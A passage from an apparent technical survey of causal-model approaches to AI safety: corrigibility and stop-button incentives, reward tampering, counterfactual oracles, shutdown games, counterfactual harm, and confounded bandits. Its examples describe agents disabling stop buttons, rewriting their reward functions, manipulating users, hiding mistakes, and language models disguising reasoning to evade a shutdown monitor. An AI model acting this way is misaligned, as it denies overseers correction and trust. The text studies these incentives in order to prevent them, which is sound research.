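The alteration can also create conflicts. In simulations Holtman describes, people in a planning world attack the agent because their means of correcting it does not work. The real agent then bases its actions on this fight, even though real people have less reason to start one.

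### Paying the agent for being stopped

An older approach keeps the model accurate and changes the utility instead. Suppose the robot receives utility c when its owner stops it. Leaving the button alone is now worth 5 + 0.5c, so the robot still disables it if c is below 8. But if the robot can guarantee a press by giving up 1 unit of utility, it does so when c − 1 is more than 5 + 0.5c, which means when c is above 12. The safe range narrows as interfering takes away less utility, and only c = 10 works however small that loss is. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that setting the utility of being stopped too low rewards preventing a press, and setting it too high rewards causing one. If it is too high, an agent might do harm on purpose so that its programmers shut it down.

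Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, gives a formula for the right payment. Let X be an event such as a press. For each history up to X, let U₁ be the expected utility if X happens and U₀ the expected utility if it does not. In every world where X happens, the new utility is

v = u − U₁ + U₀.

Both outcomes now have the same expected utility, so the agent gains nothing by changing the probability of X. For the robot, U₁ is 0 and U₀ is 10, so being stopped gives it a utility of 10, and disabling the button would reduce its utility by 1. In Armstrong's example, an AI wired to explosives might still turn against people, but it would have no reason to seize the detonator first.

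Armstrong preferred X to be a quantum measurement, whose probability the agent cannot change, but a human press depends on what the human sees. Carey and Everitt (2023) show in *Human Control* that before the button stage, a utility-indifferent agent maximises its expected task reward given that no press occurs. Suppose the robot can take a shortcut that is worth 12 if it works and 0 if it fails, with equal probability, and the owner presses exactly when she sees it failing. Given no press, the shortcut is worth 12, so the robot prefers it to the ordinary route, worth 10. In Holtman's planning world, where a press changes nothing, the shortcut is worth 6. This is again the difference between observing that nobody pressed and intervening so that a press has no effect.

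### Changing the reward function

Stopping an agent is a crude way to correct it. People may instead want to replace its reward function while it runs. For example, they may have asked it to maximise the number of smiling people, and it has started handing out drugs. Holtman gives the agent an input terminal for replacing the reward function.

The terminal also gives the agent an incentive to rewrite its reward function. Suppose that at each step it can either make 10 paperclips or type in a reward function that always returns 10 to the power 10,000. Over two steps, making paperclips earns 20, while rewriting the function earns 0 on the first step and 10 to the power 10,000 on the second. An agent that plans with an accurate model will therefore rewrite the function. It would fight people for the terminal even with only a 1% chance of winning.

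In the safer planning world, the arrows into every future reward come from the terminal's present signal instead of its later ones. Typing then earns 0 + 10 and making paperclips still earns 20, so the agent makes paperclips. When its owners actually enter a new function, the agent reads it at the next step and plans with it. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) had described a similar terminal that used a balancing term like Armstrong's. The two designs behave identically, but the newer one's diagram shows that the path is missing.

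Judging future outcomes by the present reward function is a more general principle. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) call it current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work. They show that it comes in two forms with opposite effects. In their grid world, an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its installed reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the function is corrected. The agent can also change the function by stepping on special tiles.

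| Agent | How it plans | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Counts reward from whatever function is installed at each step | Makes rocks and diamonds both rewarding, then collects both |
| Considers later changes | Uses the present function, but expects its later actions to follow the later function | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Ignores later changes | Uses the present function and assumes its later actions will too | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |

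The second agent avoids the user because it predicts that it will stop collecting rocks once corrected. The third doesn't predict this, so it doesn't count a correction as a loss when it plans. It works like Holtman's terminal agent. Both depend on the reward function having no other influence on the world. For example, if other people could read the function, the agent might change it to persuade them that the agent would cooperate.

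Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also discuss a counterfactual reward function, the one the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent cannot change this function by manipulating the user, and in the grid world the agent pursues diamonds. But it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. This is a serious drawback because people often correct a system for something it has just done.

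### An oracle whose answers nobody reads

Holtman applies the same method to an oracle, a system that only answers questions about the future. Suppose someone asks whether a bank will fail. If the oracle displays "yes", customers withdraw their money and the bank certainly fails. If it displays "no", the bank fails with probability 0.05. An oracle that maximises accuracy answers "yes", because that answer is always right, and so causes the failure it predicts.

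The counterfactual oracle plans as if people will see a blank screen whatever it answers, so it can no longer earn reward by causing the outcome it predicts. If the bank fails with probability 0.1 in that scenario, "no" is right 90% of the time and "yes" 10%, so the oracle answers "no".

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed an oracle whose answers were sometimes actually erased before anyone saw them. Holtman's erasures happen only in the planning world, so users never lose an answer, but the oracle gets no data on what people do when the screen is blank. He suggests that it learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. The design also works less well if people who see a blank screen ask another oracle, because the prediction then describes a world in which they followed that oracle's advice.

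### No reason to protect the button

Now suppose the robot can gain 0.1 by breaking up the button for parts. In the planning world, breaking the button is worth 10.1 and leaving it alone is worth 10, so the robot breaks it. The robot would also break it under utility indifference. In both cases, it has no incentive to prevent a press, but also none to keep the button.

Soares and colleagues recognised this gap. As Carey and Everitt report, they found that a utility-indifferent agent need not preserve equipment used only for shutdown, ensure it receives the right instruction, or avoid building agents that disobey. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* lists as an open problem how to make an agent preserve its button without trying to prevent or cause a press.

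Holtman has given two replies. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) proves that his agents develop an incentive to protect key parts of their safety layer, except in hostile environments that contain forces strong enough to break it. In the 2021 paper, he considers an agent that might melt down its input terminal to make paperclips, and advises placing the terminal far from the factory and supplying scrap nearby that is easier to get. For the robot, this means that it must lose more than 0.1 by breaking the button. That may work for known uses of the parts, but the designers have to foresee every way the robot could benefit from them.

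Changing the objective deals with the gap more directly. Under causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, the robot plans for two worlds, one where an intervention makes its owner request shutdown and one where an intervention makes her not request it. Suppose each world has a weight of 0.5, and the robot gets a reward of 10 for stopping in the first and 10 for finishing in the second. Keeping the button is then worth 10, while breaking it is worth about 5 because the robot would not stop in the first world. The robot therefore keeps the button, and for the same reason it avoids building helpers that would not stop. But both interventions fix the request whatever the robot does, so it has no reason to keep its owner well informed and would hide its mistakes from her if that gained it 0.1.

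Another answer is to make the robot uncertain about what its owner wants. Suppose it thinks that finishing is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to her, and that she presses the button exactly when it is −10. With a working button, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it breaks the button and carries on, it expects 0.1. The off-switch game, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uses this idea, with a press giving the agent evidence about its true objective.

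According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the result holds only if the agent's uncertainty is well calibrated and the human's presses of the stop button are informative enough. Even then, an agent that can get the same information elsewhere may disable the button, learn what it needs, and decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a finding by Garber and colleagues that an agent with private information may resist shutdown even when it shares the human's goals.

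Agents that build other agents remain a problem for Holtman's design as well. A helper built to maximise reward in the planning world probably would not have a stop button, since a button has no value there. The limit on expected utility applies to the main agent and its helpers together, but if the limit takes effect after a helper has started, it stops only the main agent.

### Responses that designers do and do not want

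An agent that doesn't tamper with its stop button can still ignore it when someone presses it. If the robot could choose whether to stop, and earned 10 for finishing and 0 for stopping, it would see the press and carry on. Holtman avoids this by making the stop a fixed rule outside the planner. Designers who want stopping to follow from the objective need to give the agent what *Agent Incentives* calls a response incentive.

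A policy responds to a variable X if, for some setting of the exogenous variables, an intervention on X changes the decision. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for diagrams with one decision, a two-step test on the graph shows where a response incentive is possible.

1. Remove the information link from every observation that cannot help. An observation cannot help if, to someone who knows the decision and the other observations, it gives no further information about any utility that the decision can affect. The resulting graph is the minimal reduction of the diagram.
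2. Look for a directed path from X to the decision. A response incentive on X is possible if and only if there is one.

If no path remains, some optimal policy uses only the remaining observations, so changing X cannot change its decision. If a path remains, one can choose functions that send useful information along it, so every optimal policy must respond to changes in X.

If the robot gets no reward for stopping, the button press gives no information about utility once the decision is known, so the first step removes the link from the press to the decision. If the utility rewards stopping after a press and finishing otherwise, the link stays and a response incentive is possible, which the designers want in this case.

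The other example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects her education, and her education affects her grade. The predictor receives utility for accuracy. Gender affects none of these variables and so cannot improve the prediction. The first step therefore removes the link from gender to the prediction, but the path from race through high school to the prediction remains.

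Suppose students from one school average 80 at university and students from another average 70. The most accurate predictor predicts 80 for an applicant from the first school. Suppose also that she would have gone to the second school if her race had been different. Her predicted score would then have been 70. Every optimal predictor responds to race like this, but none needs to respond to gender.

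This is unfair by a definition that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A decision is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute A if, for every applicant with attribute a and every alternative a′,

Pr(D would be d if A were a′ | observations, a) = Pr(D = d | observations, a).

Both sides condition on the observations actually made, which are used to infer the applicant's exogenous values. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this condition if and only if A has a response incentive. An earlier graphical test checks only for a directed path from the attribute to the decision. It flags both race and gender, because a predictor could respond to either. The response-incentive test flags only race, because race is the only one of the two that a predictor might have to respond to in order to be accurate.

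The university can remove the incentive by withholding the high school from the predictor, though this makes its predictions less accurate. When the predictor had the school, race added no further information about the grade. Without the school, race would help predict the grade, so a new input that happens to correlate with race could bring the unfairness back.

### Conditions for a safe shutdown

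Making an agent respond to a request does not ensure that the request is the right one. Carey and Everitt represent both parts of the problem in a structural causal influence model (SCIM), which Carey (2024) calls a shutdown game in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. The agent acts, the human may request shutdown, and the agent acts again. The system then shuts down or continues, which affects the human's utility.

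In one example, a chatbot talks to a user who is equally likely to benefit from the conversation or be harmed by it. Continuing is worth 1 to her if she benefits and −1 if she is harmed, and shutdown is worth 0. Without manipulation, she requests shutdown exactly when the conversation harms her, but the chatbot can manipulate her into making the opposite request.

| Chatbot's policy | Utility if the chat benefits her | Utility if it harms her | Average |
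|---|---|---|---|
| Does not manipulate, obeys | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Does not manipulate, always continues | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Manipulates, obeys | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Manipulates, does the opposite of what she requests | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Carey and Everitt give three conditions that together guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0.

- Obedience: if an intervention makes her request shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1. This includes any other agents it has built.
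- Vigilance: she requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, continuing has a lower expected utility than shutting down.
- Caution: shutting the system down would give her an expected utility of at least 0.

The proof assumes a vigilant human, who requests shutdown whenever it would be better for her, and an obedient agent, which complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. Her expected utility is therefore at least what she would get from shutdown, and caution requires this to be at least 0. Without caution, a chatbot could make itself indispensable, for instance by taking over a user's medication schedule, so that even a vigilant user would have to keep it running.

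The last policy in the table gives her the same average as the first but is not obedient. It works only while the chatbot is right about what she wants. If she changed her mind and wanted it to do as she said, it would still do the opposite. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and keeps the human vigilant if and only if it still does at least as well as shutdown after any change in her values and behaviour that leaves her vigilant.

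The conditions allow some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, if the total effect was good enough for a vigilant human to let it continue.

The three conditions are also hard to build into an objective. Both kinds of indifference need the extra assumption that the agent leaves the human vigilant, and the chatbot that hides its mistakes would violate it. Carey and Everitt propose maximising reward with the three conditions as constraints, which works by definition if any policy meets them. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who knew that utility could have the agent maximise it directly and would have much less need for a stop button. Their suggested approximations include training AI advisers to debate a plan in front of the human and favouring actions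 with small or reversible effects.

### Corrigible goals without a causal diagram

More recent work uses Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The result closest to a planning world is in Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025). Hudson first lets the agent refuse any correction without penalty. Hudson then sets the agent's reward for an action to the total reward it would expect under its original goal if it took that action and refused all corrections at that step, plus a small bonus δ if it actually accepts them.

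| Robot's action | Original value | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button, refuses to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Leaves the button, agrees to stop | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Disables the button, refuses to stop | 9 | 9 |
| Disables the button, agrees to stop | 9 | 9 + δ |

The robot now leaves the button alone and stops when its owner presses it. It considers only the reward for its present action, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later. Hudson proves that the transformation works for any goal that does not include preserving itself as an end in itself, and that it does not reduce performance before the first correction arrives. In experiments, the transformation produced corrigible behaviour in grid worlds. Describing the new goal in the prompt also greatly reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down.

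The robot that can gain 0.1 from the button's parts would still break the button, because doing so now earns 10.1 + δ. Hudson notes that the transformation discourages interference only when interfering reduces the robot's reward, and advises designers to make sure that it always does.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the original ban on an agent causing a shutdown request, because encouraging people to shut the agent down may be right if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. The paper also lets the required behaviour depend on the circumstances.

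*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every environment of a broad class, if the agent maximises its discounted sum over time. The result does not apply to Hudson's agent because that agent looks only one step ahead. The paper's solution is to use several reward functions in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task. If one of the safety rewards covers the button, no gain on the task can justify breaking the button. The designers still have to define what counts as breaking it, and an agent may find a way to do so that their definition omits.

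## Two treatments with the same cure rate: harm as a counterfactual utility

Path-specific objectives and planning worlds use counterfactuals to remove an incentive. A counterfactual can also be part of the utility itself, measuring how much worse off an agent has made someone. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) introduces the idea with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

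Treatment 1 has a recovery rate of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as treatment 2. But everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, while treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered untreated. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1 for this reason. An agent that maximises the survival rate has no preference between the two.

### Harm relative to a default action

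Richens and colleagues start from the most widely accepted account of harm in philosophy, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a default action ā, which whoever asks the question has to choose. It could be no treatment, a placebo or standard care. If the agent took action a and the outcome was y, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y would have been y* under ā | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)},

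where the sum runs over all outcomes y*. The probability comes from the usual three steps of abduction, action and prediction. The maximum keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off under ā. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. Averaged over outcomes, benefit minus harm always equals the difference in expected utility between a and ā.

If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the default is no treatment, the expected harm of a treatment is the probability that a patient dies after it but would have lived without it. To compute this, Richens and colleagues use an SCM with three independent exogenous variables. A patient is robust against the disease with probability 0.5, resistant to treatment 1 with probability 0.4, and allergic to treatment 2 with probability 0.2. Without treatment, only robust patients recover. With treatment 1, patients recover if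 they are robust or not resistant, and with treatment 2, they recover if they are not allergic.

No robust patients die after treatment 1, so its harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills the 20% of patients who are allergic, half of whom are robust, so its harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

| Action | Survival rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
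| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The agent then maximises V = U − λh, a utility with a harm penalty, where λ is its harm aversion. The expected V is 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2, so the agent chooses treatment 1 for any positive λ. If only treatment 2 is available, the agent uses it when λ is below 3.

Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. A risk-averse agent, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return, never makes the trade, whatever the multiple. It rescales the investment or, if the multiple is large enough, cancels it, because it treats losses from market swings as if it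 had caused them. A harm-averse agent, with the unchanged investment as its default, makes the trade if its harm aversion λ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20.

Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to a published dose-response model for the antipsychotic aripiprazole, taken from a meta-analysis of randomised trials. Utility was the reduction in symptoms, and the default was a dose of zero. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day without a penalty and 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Near the best dose, giving up 0.2% of the average effect halves the expected harm, and giving up 2% reduces it by 90%. These numbers come from a formula that includes a counterfactual assumption, that a patient would have the same residual noise at every dose. The noise therefore cancels out of the comparison with no drug.

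### Why a score for outcomes is not enough

Richens and colleagues prove that no ordinary score can produce the same behaviour under all conditions, even one that deducts more for a death after treatment 2 than for one after treatment 1. Their result covers every objective that averages some number J(a, x, y), which depends only on the action, the context and the outcome. Examples include expected utility and a reward learned from human feedback.

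An action is strictly harmful if another action has at least the same expected utility and less expected harm. For every J, some change in how outcomes come about makes maximising J lead to strictly harmful actions, even if the agent retrains under the new conditions. The theorem assumes that there are at least two actions besides the default and that every action's best outcome has higher utility than any other action's worst.

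The proof uses changes that leave all the recorded rates the same. Suppose an agent must pick one of the two treatments in each of two populations. In the first, the treatments work as described. In the second, they swap roles, so treatment 1 kills the 20% who are allergic to it, including those who would have survived untreated, while those who die after treatment 2 would have died anyway. In both populations, 50% survive without treatment and 80% survive with either treatment. Any J therefore has the same averages in both, and an agent that picks treatment 1 in the first population also picks it in the second, where it kills the 10% of patients who are allergic but would have survived untreated.

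They also prove that an agent that maximises the utility with the harm penalty never chooses a strictly harmful action, but this assumes that the agent has the correct SCM for each population. New survival rates would not help it find that model, because the rates are the same. The result therefore shows that scores for outcomes leave out information needed for harm aversion. It does not show that a counterfactual agent could obtain that information, or how likely a harmful change is.

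### What a trial leaves open

In a trial of either treatment, 50% of patients survive without it and 80% survive with it. We write h for the probability that a patient would live without the treatment and die with it. As with the late robot, nobody can observe both outcomes in one patient, so the trial results are compatible with any h from 0 to 0.2.

| Type of patient | h = 0 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.2 |
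|---|---|---|---|
| Lives either way | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Lives only without treatment | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Lives only with treatment | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Dies either way | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The difference between the treatments therefore comes entirely from the description of how they work, "no effect" in one case and "kills" in the other. Doctors may have evidence for such a description, for example from examining the patients who died. But knowing that treatment 2 kills through an allergy is not enough to determine h, which would be 0.2 if only robust people had the allergy and 0 if only the others did. The figure of 0.1 depends on assuming that allergy and robustness are independent.

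*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) gives a general condition for when this problem arises. It considers losses that depend on what would have happened under every available action. Given data as good as a randomised trial's, the average loss is identifiable if and only if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each action's outcome. A harm penalty is not such a sum, because it applies only when the same patient would survive without treatment and die with it.

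Designers can make an assumption that determines h. It is 0 if the treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it, and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if a patient's outcomes with and without the treatment are independent. Designers can also prepare for the worst case by using the upper bound on harm in the penalty, as Richens and colleagues suggest. This guarantees that the agent never accepts more harm per unit of benefit than the designers allow. But both treatments then count as having a harm of 0.2, so the agent no longer prefers treatment 1. When λ is above 1.5, it refuses to use either one, even though treatment 1 may be harmless.

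The problem is easier where people have already recorded the results of the default action. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that narrow the options for a human expert. The default is the expert deciding alone, so the system can do harm only in cases the expert would have got right. Under certain assumptions, designers can use past data to estimate or bound the average harm and to choose settings that keep it below a limit.

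### Counterfactuals over many steps

A course of treatment involves many decisions, and each one adds uncertainty. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) start from a record of states and actions and ask whether other actions would have led to a better result. At each step, a type, like the robot's weather, fixes the next state for every combination of state and action. With three states and two actions, there are already 729 types, and the transition probabilities do not determine how likely each one is.

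Much of the earlier work picked one compatible model, usually a Gumbel-max model. Lally and colleagues instead compute the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities that any compatible model allows. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) had done this for known transition probabilities. The new work also covers transition probabilities estimated from limited data, which are known only to within an interval. It gives formulas for the bounds, which avoids a search through all the models. The upper bounds are all exact, and the lower bounds are exact in all but one case, where they can be lower than the true minimum.

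Lally and colleagues use these bounds to look for the smallest set of changed actions that would have secured a required result under every compatible model. In their sepsis treatment example, changing one dose may be enough to save a patient under the best estimates, but under other estimates that the data also support, she might have deteriorated whatever the dose at that step. A robust answer would therefore have to change more than that dose.

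Without two further assumptions, the bounds are often too wide to be useful, running from 0 to 1. The first, counterfactual monotonicity, is that observing an outcome never makes it less likely in the counterfactual case. For the two treatments, this limits h to at most 0.1. The second, counterfactual stability, is that the outcome can change only to one whose probability relative to the observed outcome is higher under the new action.

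The stability assumption implies that treatment 2 harms no one. Survival is four times as likely as death with treatment 2, and only as likely as death without it. Taking the treatment away makes survival relatively less likely, so under stability everyone who died after treatment 2 would also have died without it. So h is 0, and there can be no robust patients with an allergy, whom the harm penalty was supposed to protect. Designers who want to measure harm therefore need a reason to believe stability holds, other than the narrower bounds it gives them.

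### Who chooses the default?

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to measuring harm against a default action. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard drug, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than her illness. The doctor clearly harmed her. But if the default is to follow clinical guidelines, the doctor took the default action, and the harm relative to that action is 0 by definition. They instead propose a default utility, a baseline level of well-being. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome below this level rather than a better one.

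Richens and colleagues reply that the default action is only a baseline for comparison and may itself be harmful or wrong. To find out whether the drug harmed the patient, one should compare it with no treatment, and the harm is then positive. This answers the example, but it means a designer cannot use one default for every question about harm.

Both sides accept that the right default depends on the situation. Not giving a friend golf clubs does not harm him, but a shop clerk who withholds clubs that a customer has paid for harms the customer. Richens and colleagues handle the difference by changing the default action. Beckers and colleagues instead change the default utility, and they use this approach to explain why withholding a tip may harm a waiter in the United States but not in parts of Europe.

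Whether an action counts as harm also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In an example by Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car is about to hit a stationary car and steers into a safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob, less than doing nothing would have. The manufacturer counts only these two actions, and can argue that the car was justified in choosing the lesser injury. Bob says that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle unhurt. With this third action in the model, the car did him what Beckers and colleagues call strict harm, which requires that the alternative would not have been even worse. The definition makes clear that the two sides disagree about which actions to include, but it does not settle who is right.

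### Deaths that would have happened anyway

The other dispute concerns pre-emption, where one cause produces an effect before another can. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him if he had still been alive. He would have died even without the heart attack, so by a simple comparison it did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues use Halpern's definition of actual causation, which allows other variables to be held at their actual values. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill Batman and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

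In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues count every death after treatment 2 as harm, because the drug killed the patient before the disease could. Treatment 2 therefore harms 20% of patients. They also compare each treatment with all the alternatives and take being cured as the default, so treatment 1 harms those who die after it but would have survived with treatment 2. If the effects are independent, that is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of patients. They reject "no treatment" as the default because it implies that a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. With that default, if minimising harm were the only aim, leaving everyone untreated would be better than treatment 2. Under the combined utility of Richens and colleagues, leaving everyone untreated is better only if λ is above 3.

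Richens and colleagues object that every patient is at least as likely to survive with treatment 1 as with no treatment. They would call treatment 1 less effective for some patients rather than harmful to them. Medical researchers usually measure a drug's harms against a placebo.

To handle pre-emption, they measure harm along chosen causal paths. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have, they leave out the path by which Alice's theft prevents Eve's, so the measure counts Alice's theft as harm. Beckers and colleagues object that there is no rule for choosing the paths, so the modeller can tailor the result.

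Richens and colleagues argue that this freedom is necessary because two cases with the same causal model can require different judgments about harm. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which prevents a more skilled thief from taking $2. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. They think the thief did harm and the shooter, on balance, did not. To reach both judgments, one has to leave out the path through the prevented act in the first case and keep it in the second.

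Their best counterexample to actual causation is a drowning soldier. An officer could swim out to save him, but two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot the soldier if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. A rescue attempt would not have saved him. But if one holds fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire and then adds the rescue, the soldier lives. Beckers and colleagues' definition therefore implies that the officer harmed him.

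A simple comparison can miss harm, as in the Batman example, while holding facts fixed can find too much harm, as in the soldier example. So a designer who wants an agent to avoid harm must still decide which facts to hold fixed or which paths to count. This choice also affects what the agent can compute. Checking for harm under Beckers and colleagues' definition probably takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. They expect realistic models to be small, but Richens and colleagues point out that the method does not fit even their own dose-response model, which has a continuous range of doses.

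### Should harm count extra?

A related debate in medicine is whether to give harm extra weight. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the standard rule of treating whenever the average effect is positive. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl want to consider the probabilities of benefit and harm separately. Beckers and colleagues show that this proposal amounts to treating only if the probability of benefit is more than 1 + λ times the probability of harm. With λ = 0, this is the standard rule.

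*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) gives an example in which the extra weight on harm leads to an absurd choice. A person must spin and fire either a six-chamber gun or a seven-chamber gun, each loaded with one bullet. The seven-chamber gun is better, with a survival rate of 6/7 instead of 5/6. If the six-chamber gun is the default and the two spins are independent, switching to seven chambers has a 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 chance of killing someone who would have lived, and a 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 chance of saving someone who would have died. When λ is above 0.2, the penalty for harm (λ × 5/42) exceeds the net gain in survival (1/42), and an agent would keep the more dangerous gun.

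One of their remedies is to stop treating the result of a spin that never happened as a fact about the person. The utility then applies to the person's chance of survival with each gun, and the seven-chamber gun does no harm. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) generalises Pearl's models in this direction by rejecting the assumption that hidden inputs settle every outcome in advance. The remedy suits a spin better than an allergy, because a patient has the allergy before she takes the drug.

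*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends the extra weight on harm by applying the same numbers to a bail decision. Suppose that 5/6 of arrested people would avoid rearrest if a judge released them without bail, and 6/7 would if the judge demanded cash bail. A judge might reasonably hesitate to demand bail, even though it leads to slightly fewer rearrests on average, because some people would be rearrested only because of it. On this view, whether an extra penalty for harm makes sense depends on the decision, as it does for any utility.

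Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a problem that appears with three or more options. In their example of three tuberculosis treatments, B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. Such a cycle can arise when harm is measured by the share of patients who do worse. Suppose one third of patients do best on A, then B, then C; another third on B, then C, then A; and the last third on C, then A, then B. Two thirds of patients then do worse on B than on A, two thirds on C than on B, and two thirds on A than on C. Sawant and Stensrud recommend ranking treatments by expected utility, which cannot produce a cycle. Comparing every treatment with one fixed default also avoids cycles, since each treatment then gets a single number, but a different default can give a different ranking.

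## A gambler and an imitator: choices that share a hidden cause with their results

In what philosophers call the smoking lesion problem, smoking does not cause cancer, but a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Suppose half of the population carries the gene. Of the carriers, 80% smoke and 20% get cancer, whether or not they smoke. Of the non-carriers, 20% smoke and none get cancer. Then 80% of smokers carry the gene, so 16% of smokers get cancer, compared with 4% of non-smokers. But 10% of the population would get cancer whether everybody smoked or nobody did. Smoking is evidence that a person has a higher risk of cancer, but it does not raise that risk.

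Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give a formula for each way of calculating. Here s is the hidden state (the gene), a is the action, e is the result, and both sums run over all hidden states:

P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) P(s | a)

P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) P(s)

Conditioning on smoking raises the probability of the gene from 0.5 to 0.8. Intervening to make someone smoke leaves it at 0.5, because smoking doesn't change a person's genes. Evidential decision theory ranks actions using the conditional probabilities, and causal decision theory uses the interventional ones.

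In the structural causal influence models (SCIMs) of the earlier sections, a hidden cause can influence a decision only through what the agent observes. Given the observations, conditioning on the decision and intervening on it therefore give the same answer. This assumption fails for a smoker whose gene influences her decision other than through what she observes.

The assumption holds again if she can observe how the gene affects her. Suppose the gene works through a craving, and that so far everyone with the craving has smoked and nobody else has. A woman who notices the craving has a 16% chance of cancer whether she smokes or resists, because smoking would tell her nothing more about her genes. Here the craving doesn't affect which choice is better, but in other cases an inclination can.

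### The casino

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes an imaginary casino that has studied its customers and found that drunk gamblers choose a slot machine that is blinking, while sober ones choose one that is not. The gamblers are unaware of this habit. The casino installs two machines, one of which is blinking at any time. The machines detect whether a gambler is drunk and set her chance of winning accordingly.

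| Gambler | Blinking machine | Machine she goes to | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The four situations are equally likely. Gamblers who follow their inclination always pick the worse machine and win 15% of the time on average. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so inspectors run a randomised trial, paying gamblers to play a machine chosen by coin toss. Each machine then pays out at a rate of (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30, so the casino passes.

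The two machines have the same payout rate, 15% in the records of ordinary play and 30% in the trial. An agent that learns only the average effect of playing each machine can therefore do no better than choosing at random.

The agent does better if it considers how often each machine would pay out given the one it was about to play. Gamblers inclined to play machine 1 are either sober with machine 2 blinking or drunk with machine 1 blinking. Machine 1 pays out for them at a rate of (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15, but machine 2 would pay out at a rate of (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45. For gamblers inclined to play machine 2, the rates are reversed. A gambler who always switches therefore wins 45% of the time, which is also the best possible rate for someone who could see both hidden conditions.

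In general, if x is the action the agent is inclined to take, the rule is to choose the action a that maximises

E[Y with X set to a | X would have been x],

where Y is the payout. This is a counterfactual, because it combines the choice the agent would have made with the result of a possibly different one.

### Measuring an inclination

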